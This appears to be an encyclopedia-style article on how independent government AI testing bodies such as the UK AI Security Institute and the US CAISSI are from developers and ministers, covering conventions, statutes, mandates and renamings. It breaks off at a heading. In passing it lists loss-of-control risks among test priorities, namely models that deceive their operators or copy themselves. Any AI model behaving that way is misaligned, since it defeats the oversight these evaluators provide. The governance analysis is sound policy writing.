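# Independence of government AI evaluation bodies

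## What government AI evaluators do and what independence means for them

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and reports the results. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small testing unit inside the US Commerce Department, which by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before the public can use them. Ministers, security agencies and the companies read the results.

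Nearly all of those readers have a stake in the results. A developer, a company that builds the models under test, would like a clean report before a launch. A politician who has promised growth from AI, or is in a dispute with one of the companies, would prefer some results to others. The evaluator depends on both, since developers supply the models and politicians control the budget and the director's post. It is independent if it can still report results they do not want to hear.

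### How the British and American bodies began

The UK set up the first government AI evaluation body in November 2023, the month it hosted a global summit on AI safety. Ministers made the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the prime minister had announced that April, permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The new institute would evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers wanted its evaluations to be "independent of commercial pressures", but they made no similar promise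 about pressure from ministers.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The US institute followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order and was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for each company to give the institute major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Other countries quickly copied the idea, and a year after the summit the British AI Safety Institute counted ten such bodies in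 an international network.

Both institutes' names and mandates have since changed. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In autumn 2026, the center's name changed to CAISSI to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

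### What the testers do

Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which the evaluator examines a model before the developer releases it. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide a version with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. They can test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

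The UK's AI Safety Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and described three evaluation methods. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. Uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, measure how much AI helps people such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task.

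Evaluators have to interpret the results of these methods, so a finding combines a test result with the evaluator's judgement of what it shows. In July 2026, for example, the US center published a finding on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model's scores on a battery of tests, along with the center's judgement that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release and that its record on safeguards and security was "mixed".

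### Why an evaluator is not a regulator

Most government AI evaluators cannot set or enforce binding rules as a regulator can. When the UK government founded its institute, it wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. Its definition of an evaluation also ruled out a pass/fail test. IAPS found that the American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers, while the EU's counterpart sets standards that feed into regulation. ABC News contrasts this with car safety in the United States, where the federal highway safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and also sets national standards.

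Without such powers, an evaluator needs the developer's consent, at least for a model that is not yet public. Developers give this consent through access agreements, which let the evaluator test a model, often before release. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, describes the leading companies' participation as voluntary, and the British arrangement also began with a pledge from companies. An evaluator may not need an agreement once a model is released. The US center could assess GLM-5.2 from a public download, and the UK institute regularly tests models that are already on the market, but by then people are using them.

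Testing and regulation are less separate in the US in practice than on paper. The Commerce Department, the US center's parent, also has the power to restrict models, and it temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, claims that the administration uses an unpublished framework to evaluate which models companies may release, though he concedes that almost nobody knows what is in it. If the center's findings inform such decisions, a developer's consent is less voluntary than the agreements suggest.

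### The path of a finding

A finding goes through six steps: access to the model, choice of tests, testing, drafting of the judgement, publication, and use by decision-makers. A developer or politician can distort the outcome at any of these steps without falsifying any numbers.

Withholding a model is the crudest way to interfere with an evaluator, because the evaluator cannot report on a model it cannot test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although the institute had tested OpenAI's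 GPT-6 Astra before release. The American side said it wanted to secure US systems first, and that may well be the whole reason, but the institute still did not get Anthropic's model.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses its tests. The UK institute's first list of priorities covered misuse, societal harms, weak safeguards and loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. According to the US center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its national security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A narrow list can be reasonable when staff are few. But a minister who wanted to avoid findings about loss of control could leave it off the list, and no tester would have to suppress any results.

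A developer has more room to influence the results while the tests are running. For example, it might deliver the model three days before launch, with the safeguards still on and a low cap on the number of attempts. If the model then fails at a dangerous task, the testers may record the failure accurately, but the low score reflects these conditions as much as the model. From the start, the UK government listed cases "where system capabilities are underestimated by evaluators" among the institute's research problems.

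Officials can change what readers conclude from an evaluation by changing how the report is written, without altering any scores. The GLM-5.2 assessment found the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. An official who wanted to reassure Congress about Chinese competition could insist that the summary open with the six-month gap, while one who wanted to raise alarm could open with the finding that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. The choice of comparison group also affects readers' conclusions. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US reference models, but it looked potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST published both comparisons, but it could have omitted either one without introducing an error.

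Once an evaluation is finished, someone decides whether and when to publish the finding. The US center completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. A nine-day delay does no harm, but a politician who could extend it to nine weeks might keep an awkward finding from the public until after a vote or a product launch. Pre-release access, the right of officials or developers to see a finding before the public does, also gives them time to prepare a reply or ask for changes. Findings can also be withheld entirely. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the US center had stopped publishing its research.

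Even a published finding can be misrepresented. A developer can tell customers that government scientists examined its model and let them infer approval, which is why the AI Safety Institute insisted that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". A minister can quote only the reassuring parts of a report. Journalists or rivals can catch this if the whole report is public, but hardly anyone can object if only the minister and the company have read it.

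### Independence from whom, and for what

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it makes the choices along this path, or at least those from test selection to publication, without direction from people with a stake in the result. Both developers and policymakers have such a stake, and an evaluator can be independent of one group but not the other. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in public funding, so it does not need to charge the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser and once led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute lists both facts among its strengths. They are strengths in that a tester who knows how a laboratory works will ask better questions, and one who advises the prime minister will get answers. IAPS nevertheless reports a concern among analysts that closeness to industry, however productive,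 might affect impartiality.

Commercial pressure can also reach evaluators through political officials. ABC News reports that critics of the White House's growing control over the US center fear officials there could alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expect closer ties to the White House to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The reason to have a public evaluator is its independence from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That is an overstatement, given the 40-odd evaluations at the US center. But when a government doesn't publish its findings, the public still has to rely largely on those tests.

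An evaluator can be independent without publishing everything it finds. The UK institute withholds some sensitive results, and the 2026 American agreements allow testing in classified settings. An evaluator could reach its own conclusion about how much a model helps with making a nerve agent and still be right to keep it secret. Whether secrecy compromises independence depends on who decides to withhold the result and whether that person has reasons other than its sensitivity.

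An independent evaluator also does not have to be neutral about its purpose. The US center's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing US dominance of international standards. The center could pursue this openly national mission and still decide for itself how good a Chinese model is. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which ranked a Chinese model first among open-weight systems, is at least consistent with that.

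The power to block a release is also separate from independence. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but a member of the president's cabinet runs it. An evaluator that can't block a release may still be free to write what it likes. Giving it that power could make its independence harder to keep, because people would have more reason to try to influence a finding that could stop a product.

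### Rules on paper and habits in practice

Conventions and structural protections can both keep interested parties out of these choices. A convention is a practice that officials follow because others expect it of them; no court or contract enforces it. If ministers leave the wording of findings to the scientists only because ministers always have, one phone call can end the practice without anyone outside noticing. A structural protection is built into a statute, a contract or the form of the organisation. Examples include a fixed term for the director set by an act of Parliament, and a clause in an access agreement that lets the evaluator publish over the developer's objection. Removing such a protection takes a formal and usually visible step, such as repealing the act or renegotiating the contract.

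Reformers mostly propose two ways to add structural protection. One is codification, which means writing an existing body's tasks and powers into statute. The other is to make the evaluator an arm's-length body, a public body with its own governance outside a ministry's direct line of command. Codification has been a prospect for the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) since 2024, when the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. The institute called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, which implies that it did not yet have them. In mid-2026 it still described itself as a research organisation within the science ministry.

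Formal independence is the independence that written rules give a body, and a unit inside a ministry has hardly any. Actual independence is how far the body decides without direction from those with a stake in the result. A ministry may leave its testers alone for years, while the director of a body whose statute protects its independence may still call the minister before every report. Formal independence can be assessed quickly from documents, but evidence of actual independence is scarcer and often comes from anonymous sources. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that officials at the US center had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The same article, carried by ABC News, describes the center as "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

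## Why conventions hold and when they break

Government AI evaluators have little formal independence, so their findings depend mostly on convention for protection. Where convention is the only protection, a minister could lawfully soften a finding about a dangerous model, but may still choose not to.

*Conventions of Agency Independence* (Vermeule, 2013) borrows a theory of conventions from British and Commonwealth lawyers and applies it to American agencies. In that theory, regular behaviour is a convention only if people also feel obliged to continue it. For example, American presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but this is not a convention because nobody would punish a president who skipped it.

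The obligation can rest on self-interest. Incoming British governments do not publish their predecessors' confidential papers, plausibly because they expect to leave papers of their own. It can also rest on conscience, or on a habit so deep that nobody thinks of breaking it. American presidents after Thomas Jefferson addressed Congress only in writing for more than a century, until Woodrow Wilson resumed speaking in person. Vermeule concedes that outsiders can rarely tell which motive is at work, because a calculating official and a principled one behave alike as long as breaking the rule brings no advantage.

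A calculating minister has something to lose by suppressing a finding, because a reassuring test result is useful to the government only if people believe that the evaluator would also have reported an alarming one. Vermeule describes the same bargain at the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises American presidents on what the law allows. The office's approval lends a president credibility because it sometimes refuses, so a president who wants the approvals has to accept the refusals. Staff with strong professional standards may resign in public if a minister breaks the bargain, so their standards can affect even a calculating minister's decision.

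### Courts do not enforce conventions

Nobody can sue over a broken convention. The UK Supreme Court explained why in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). The main question was whether ministers could begin Britain's departure from the European Union without an act of Parliament. Northern Irish courts had added the question of whether the Northern Ireland Assembly had to agree, because under the Sewel convention the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature concerned.

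The court ruled against ministers on the main question, because the law required an act of Parliament. It declined to intervene on the Sewel convention. It held that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians" of political conventions. They can take note of a convention while deciding a legal question, but they cannot rule on its scope or operation. The penalty for a breach is political, such as an election defeat or the loss of office.

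The Sewel convention was already in writing by then. The British and devolved governments had put it in a memorandum in 2001, noting that the document created no legal obligations. Parliament then wrote it into the Scotland Act 2016, which states that "it is recognised" that Westminster "will not normally" legislate without consent. The court read those phrases as describing political practice, and would have expected Parliament to use different words for a rule that judges could apply.

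The court relied partly on the Bill of Rights, which bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. That reason would not apply to AI testing, because a minister's edits to a test report are not such proceedings, but the court's general reason does apply. If a ministry promised in writing that ministers "will not normally" ask for changes to findings, a tester could not enforce the promise in court as a convention. The written promise might still be worth having, because it would give journalists and members of Parliament an agreed standard for calling something a breach.

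### When a breach pays

A small calculation can show what a convention depends on. It is an illustration only, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real evaluator. Suppose that a trusted evaluator is worth v to the government each year, and that the government would gain G, once, from suppressing a particular finding. Outsiders notice the breach with probability p, and if they do, they never trust the evaluator again. The government gives next year's benefits a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's a weight of δ², and so on. Losing v every year from next year onwards then costs

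δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ).

The government pays this cost only if somebody notices, so the expected loss is p times as large. A calculating government respects the convention as long as

G ≤ p·δ·v/(1−δ).

Vermeule writes that cooperation in a repeated game depends on the same factors: the players' payoffs, how heavily they discount the future and whether they can clearly see a breach.

With v = 1, the unit is the value of having a trusted evaluator for one year. A patient government (δ = 0.9) that is certain to be found out (p = 1) will suppress a finding only if the gain exceeds nine years of that value. For a less patient government (δ = 0.6) with a 30% chance of being found out (p = 0.3), the threshold is 0.45 years.

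| Largest gain the convention can withstand (v = 1) | Breach always noticed (p = 1) | Breach noticed 30% of the time (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient government (δ = 0.9) | 9 | 2.7 |
| Short-sighted government (δ = 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.45 |

A minister may care about next year as much as this one but see only a 60 percent chance, each year, of keeping the job. If the minister counts only the benefits enjoyed in office, their δ is 0.6. Frequent reshuffles therefore weaken a convention even when every minister is sensible.

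The gain from suppressing a finding, G, varies, and for most findings it is too small to tempt anyone. A convention with a threshold of 0.45 could last for years if suppressing each finding were worth 0.1, then fail the first time suppressing one was worth 1. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a convention will hold, unless some of the findings were painful to publish. Vermeule accepts that conventions give way under enough pressure. In 1940, with the economy under stress and war abroad, Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term despite the convention that presidents step down after two.

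Assuming that trust never returns makes the convention look stronger than it is. If people forgave the government after three years, the patient government's threshold would fall from 9 to about 2.4. Sometimes a government is hardly punished at all. President Obama more or less bypassed the Office of Legal Counsel to get legal approval for military action in Libya, and the political sanctions some observers predicted did not follow. The formula also leaves out conscience, which can keep an official honest well above the threshold.

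### How closeness hides a breach, and what a rule adds

The evaluator's place in government affects p more than it affects the other terms in the condition. A minister who wants to change the findings of a separate body has to write to it, summon its director or contradict it in public, and each can leave a trace. If the testers work inside the ministry, the minister can make the same request in a comment on a draft. Officials comment on drafts every day, and outsiders never see the earlier version.

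One of Vermeule's cases is a visible breach of convention. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overturned a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let pharmacies sell the morning-after pill without a prescription to buyers of any age. The law plainly allowed her to, but no health secretary had ever overruled the FDA before. Critics immediately accused her of politicising science, and a federal judge later called the intervention "obviously political". Critics could point to a specific act because the FDA had reached its own decision and Sebelius had reversed it in a signed memorandum. If her office had steered the FDA's staff earlier, there might have been no decision to reverse.

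The legal scholars Farber and O'Connell describe this quieter kind of influence in another FDA rulemaking. The agency eventually published its proposals, as the law required, but the White House's role mattered more, was less public, and was beyond the oversight of the courts.

Conventions can themselves encourage covert pressure. According to a persistent Washington story, aides to President Reagan pressed Paul Volcker, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to rule himself out for another term in 1987. Volcker denied it. Vermeule argues that even if the story is true, it shows the strength of the convention, since the aides felt they had to use back channels. That is fair, but few people can punish a breach made through back channels. Two former officials of the US center described informal reporting to a White House office to the Associated Press. Such reporting would open a back channel, though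 it would not prove that anyone had used it to change a finding.

Closeness could also make the evaluator more valuable to ministers, who may need accurate results to protect government networks, but they can get those results privately. A government could read the full report, suppress the public version and lose only outside trust, which is what v measures here.

A structural protection changes the condition in two ways. A government would have to repeal a statutory publication duty or risk defeat in court to get around it, which adds a loss C that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Those steps are also public, so p rises. The condition becomes G ≤ C + p·δ·v/(1−δ). For the short-sighted government, if C = 1 and p rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the threshold increases from 0.45 to 2.35, about five times as high. This is still far below the threshold of 9 for a patient government under constant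 watch with no legal rule.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

Political scientists use the problem of credible commitment to explain why a government would accept the extra cost C. A government may sincerely promise something today and have good reason to break the promise later. Its audience knows this and discounts the promise from the start. In the standard example, politicians promise stable prices but are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, so many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank.

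Gilardi (2007) points out in *Same, But Different* that this kind of delegation is unusual. People normally delegate to someone who shares their goals, but a government seeking credibility has to choose someone who does not. It gains credibility only if the delegate is not prone to the same changes of mind and it cannot influence the delegate's decisions. A unit inside a ministry fails the second condition almost by definition.

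*Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, distinguishes delegating for credibility from delegating for efficiency, the more ordinary motive. Governments wanted both expertise and credibility from their AI evaluators, and the two call for different designs. A minister looking for expertise would want a loyal team nearby that answers questions the same day, but for credibility would want a team that is hard for the minister to influence.

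Studies of other bodies suggest that governments do respond to the need for credibility, though not always as the theory predicts. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the independence of French administrative authorities varied with the complexity of the policy and with the need for a credible commitment in markets opening to competition. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union law to test Majone's two reasons for delegating powers to the European Commission, credibility and efficiency. To his surprise, statutory constraints were generally more associated with delegation for credibility, which suggests that lawmakers keep some control even when they delegate to make their commitments credible.

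Governments may also protect independence out of self-interest. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005), which compares regulators across 17 countries and seven sectors, considers political uncertainty alongside credible commitment as an explanation for independence. Political uncertainty is a government's fear that a rival coalition will take office and undo what it has done. A government that expects to lose power soon has a low δ and little reason to respect a convention, but it has a strong reason to write the evaluator's independence into law before its opponents take office.

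The comparison with markets has limits. When investors stop believing a government, they can move their money, which quickly affects the government. Readers of a test report on an AI model can't apply that kind of pressure, so a government has less to gain from convincing them. Majone (2000) wanted independent European agencies to work within networks of national regulators and international organisations. Foreign partners who run similar tests could be a more demanding audience for an AI evaluator, because they might notice a missing result.

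### Vermeule's objection

American lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can remove its heads only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Vermeule argues that this protection is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for independence in practice, which he says depends mostly on conventions. His argument complicates the case for protecting an evaluator by statute.

Vermeule has good evidence that an agency can be independent without express legal protection from dismissal for its members. The laws that set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no such protection. The chair of the Federal Reserve has no express protection as chair either. A count that Vermeule cites found at least thirteen such agencies. When John McCain said during the 2008 presidential campaign that he would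 fire the SEC's chair, commentators mocked him as ignorant, although on Vermeule's reading he was right about the law. In 2010 the Supreme Court decided a case on the assumption, shared by both sides, that SEC commissioners were protected from dismissal, even though their statute doesn't say so.

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, is his main example of why protection from removal isn't sufficient for independence. The president can remove its members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Congress expected them to be impartial. Yet the board's decisions lean towards unions under Democratic presidents and towards management under Republicans. Presidents don't need to fire anyone, because they can appoint people whose votes they can predict. Employers and unions also press presidents to do this, because a win for one side at the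 board is often a loss for the other.

If Vermeule is right, a new act of Parliament could leave an evaluator as exposed as before, while a unit with no legal protection might be quite safe. But his evidence concerns only one legal device, protection from dismissal. Administrative Law Matters' *Vermeule on Conventions of Agency Independence* notes that American legal doctrine defines independence very narrowly, counting only the rule on removal. The labour board's weakness was in appointments, which a rule on dismissal does not cover. A duty to publish findings, or a contract that gives the evaluator its own copy of the data, would protect a different step, and the labour board's history is not evidence against either.

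Vermeule's best example also depends a good deal on law. He asks why presidents do not fire the chair of the Federal Reserve, and much of his answer is that a president would need the Senate's consent for a successor. Congress usually finds it hard to punish a president because it has to pass a measure, but here the Senate only has to refuse to confirm a nominee. The convention is real, but a statute provides the means of enforcing it. Where a minister can replace an evaluator's director alone, nobody can punish a dismissal by blocking the successor.

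The US Commission on Civil Rights shows that a convention with no legal backing can restrain a president but may not be enough on its own. Congress created the commission in 1957 inside the executive branch, without fixed terms or protection from dismissal, though people came to expect that presidents would leave it alone. When Reagan fired three of its members in 1983, they refused to go, the Senate would not confirm their replacements, and he had to accept a compromise on poor terms. Congress did not rely on the convention again, and the compromise gave the commissioners formal protection from dismissal.

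In 2013, Vermeule called it "currently unimaginable" that a president would fire the Federal Reserve's chair over economic policy. President Trump has since tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, on the ground that she may have made false statements on mortgage agreements. A court order kept her in office while she sued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. This does not directly test Vermeule's claim, because Cook was not the chair and the stated reason was not economic policy. But convention did not prevent the attempt, and the governors' express statutory protection gave her grounds to sue. Statutory protection can also fail, as it did in June 2026 when the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for Federal Trade Commission members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter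 and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

A convention's age also matters. The conventions Vermeule describes at the Federal Reserve and the SEC had decades to form, under the watch of large professions that could recognize a breach. He calls the Civil Rights Commission's independence a "proto-convention" even after 26 years, because nobody had yet tested it. The UK institute has existed only since November 2023. Ministers may already treat its findings as off limits, but Parliament cannot create a convention by passing an act, though it can pass a rule that deters interference while one forms.

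## Mandate and legal form

An evaluator's mandate is the official list of its tasks. The evaluator's legal form determines who can change that list and how easily.

### Four legal forms

A team inside a ministry is the easiest kind of evaluator to change. It needs no founding document, so a minister or senior official can use an internal instruction to give it other work, merge it with another team or close it. Outsiders may not hear of the change for months.

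A unit created by executive decision has a name and a published set of tasks, but both rest only on the authority of a minister or president. The UK institute began this way when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it on October 26, 2023. A week later, the science secretary told a House of Lords committee that the government was publishing the institute's functions and scope that day (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The government issued them as a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament without a vote. A later government can replace a command paper just as easily, though outsiders can at least compare the old tasks with the new ones.

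An arm's-length body is harder to change than a unit inside a ministry. British ministers can set up and abolish some arm's-length bodies without an act of Parliament, but to abolish one they have to take apart a separate organisation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's reorganisation of July 2026 included a new agency to run services such as recruitment, security vetting and official cars at arm's length, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same reorganisation moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, so on paper the institute now has less distance from ministers than the new agency does.

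A body founded in statute is the hardest to change, because a minister has to persuade the legislature to amend the act. But the act protects only what its wording covers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its work, including research on risks and evaluation methods. This authorisation gives the institute a basis in law but does not stop the minister from directing it.

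The US center is a unit of NIST, a statutory agency, but the center itself exists by executive decision. Bills pending in Congress would give it its own statute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* recounts that President Trump repealed the Biden order from which the center had grown. The center continued because the new administration chose to keep it.

Most other governments also created their evaluators by executive decision. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, which may explain the similarity. For bodies outside Britain and the United States, the table gives their original arrangements, plus later legislation in South Korea and the EU. Governments may have since revised some of these arrangements.

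| Evaluator | Host | Legal basis | Who can change the mandate | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office since July 2026, science ministry before | Prime minister's announcement and command paper, 2023 | Prime minister or responsible minister | Tests unreleased models by agreement; cannot block a release |
| US center (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Commerce secretary or president | Voluntary agreements, unclassified tests, voluntary standards |
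| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024; AI Act | Commission for its organisation; EU legislators for its powers | Enforces rules on general-purpose models and can demand access |
| South Korea | A state-funded research institute (ETRI) | Government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act | Science minister within the act; National Assembly beyond it | Research and evaluation; no regulatory powers |
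| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | The ministries that oversee it | Guidance and evaluation methods; no regulatory powers |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Responsible minister | Research and testing; no regulatory powers |
| Australia | Industry ministry | Government decision, 2025 | Responsible minister | Testing and advice; no regulatory powers |
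| France | Network under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, 2025; no separate legal entity | Prime minister and economy minister | Research and evaluation; no regulatory powers |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Government, with the university | Research and testing methods; no regulatory powers |

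Among government AI evaluation bodies, more legal power does not mean more distance from politics. The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers, yet it is a department of the European Commission, which also runs the EU's policy for promoting AI. Singapore's institute is based at a university and can't compel anyone to do anything.

On his first day in office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had hosted the UK's AI Security Institute since 2023, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* At the end of November, the institute's web page for its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in the abolished ministry, probably because of an old footer. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they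 face random reorganisations, so an evaluator can lose testers in a move even if its mandate stays the same.

### The UK renaming of February 2025

At the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for the UK's AI Safety Institute, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle's ministry added that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as McKeon (2025) reported in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

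Ten days later, on February 24, Kyle (2025) formally notified Parliament in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The same day he made a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which a colleague repeated in the House of Lords. In it he wrote, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". He needed no vote because no act of Parliament had ever set out the institute's tasks.

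Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his ministry dealt with bias. One programme supported the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and another worked on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for safe and responsible use. He also gave an economic reason in his remarks at the Munich Security Conference. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", promised growth from AI, and said that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks.

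Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. This was true of much of its work. The institute had always covered weapons and cyberattacks, and it apparently continued to cover loss of control, since Kyle's statement called it critical to dealing with risks that come from the models themselves. But in 2023 Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, and Kyle's ministry withdrew part of that promise. His statement does not include the number of staff or projects that had worked on bias, so the practical loss may have been small.

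The institute's work grew in other areas. Besides the criminal misuse team, Kyle announced partnerships with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community, and he wanted the institute to test open and closed models from any country. The OECD says the renaming broadened the mandate to cover AI-enabled cyber threats. This description omits the exclusion of bias from the institute's work and overstates the change, because the remit already included cyber risks.

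The critics had different concerns. One of them, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, praised the fast action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped bias from the institute's scope after promising to use it to tackle such harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried more about the new defence partnership. She warned against superficial testing that would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready.

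Kyle replied to the first complaint that other programmes handled bias, but this is only partly convincing. Funding remedies for discrimination is useful, but it does not replace testing a new model before release. If a developer's next model treated women's job applications worse than men's, the team testing unreleased models would no longer make it a priority to find out. Giving bias less priority may still have been reasonable for a small staff, but a minister with worse reasons could use the same procedure, a speech followed by a written statement, to remove loss of control from the team's priorities.

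### The US renaming of June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute through a press release, which announced plans to reform it, "under the direction of President Trump", into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce published his reasons along with a list of tasks. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used under the guise of national security, although the institute had no regulatory powers, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also said the government needed to understand rapidly developing AI systems and find vulnerabilities in American and foreign ones.

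The center kept much of its work. It would still evaluate models, write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and coordinate testing with other agencies, and it stayed inside NIST. FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, said the task list reflected an understanding that innovation and security go together, and asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority.

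Lutnick also gave the center tasks related to America's competitive position. It was to lead assessments of the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems, look for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' models, and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

Observers disagree about how new its role as industry's "primary point of contact" was. FedScoop treated this as something the old institute already did, but Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that it broke with the institute's mission of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. Both can be right, because the old institute certainly dealt with companies, but naming only industry implies that staff should give companies priority over other groups.

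Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, also traces part of the change to the Biden years. In November 2023 she attended the workshop at which NIST began planning the institute. One of the proposed working groups was on society and technology, and she asked the organisers to have every group address civil society's concerns, such as discrimination. They did not, and the society and technology group became a group on safety and security. This happened during planning, when a body's scope is easiest to alter. No minister announced the change, and few people outside the room would have noticed it.

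By March 2026 the center was describing its work largely in economic and strategic terms. Slides for an update by NIST (2026) list five focus areas under the center's chief of staff, including supporting the spread of AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China. None of the five mentions testing by name, although "secure deployment" could cover it. The center was still testing models, and the slides are weak evidence of how staff spend their time, but they do show which goals the center chose to present.

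### The change to CAISSI

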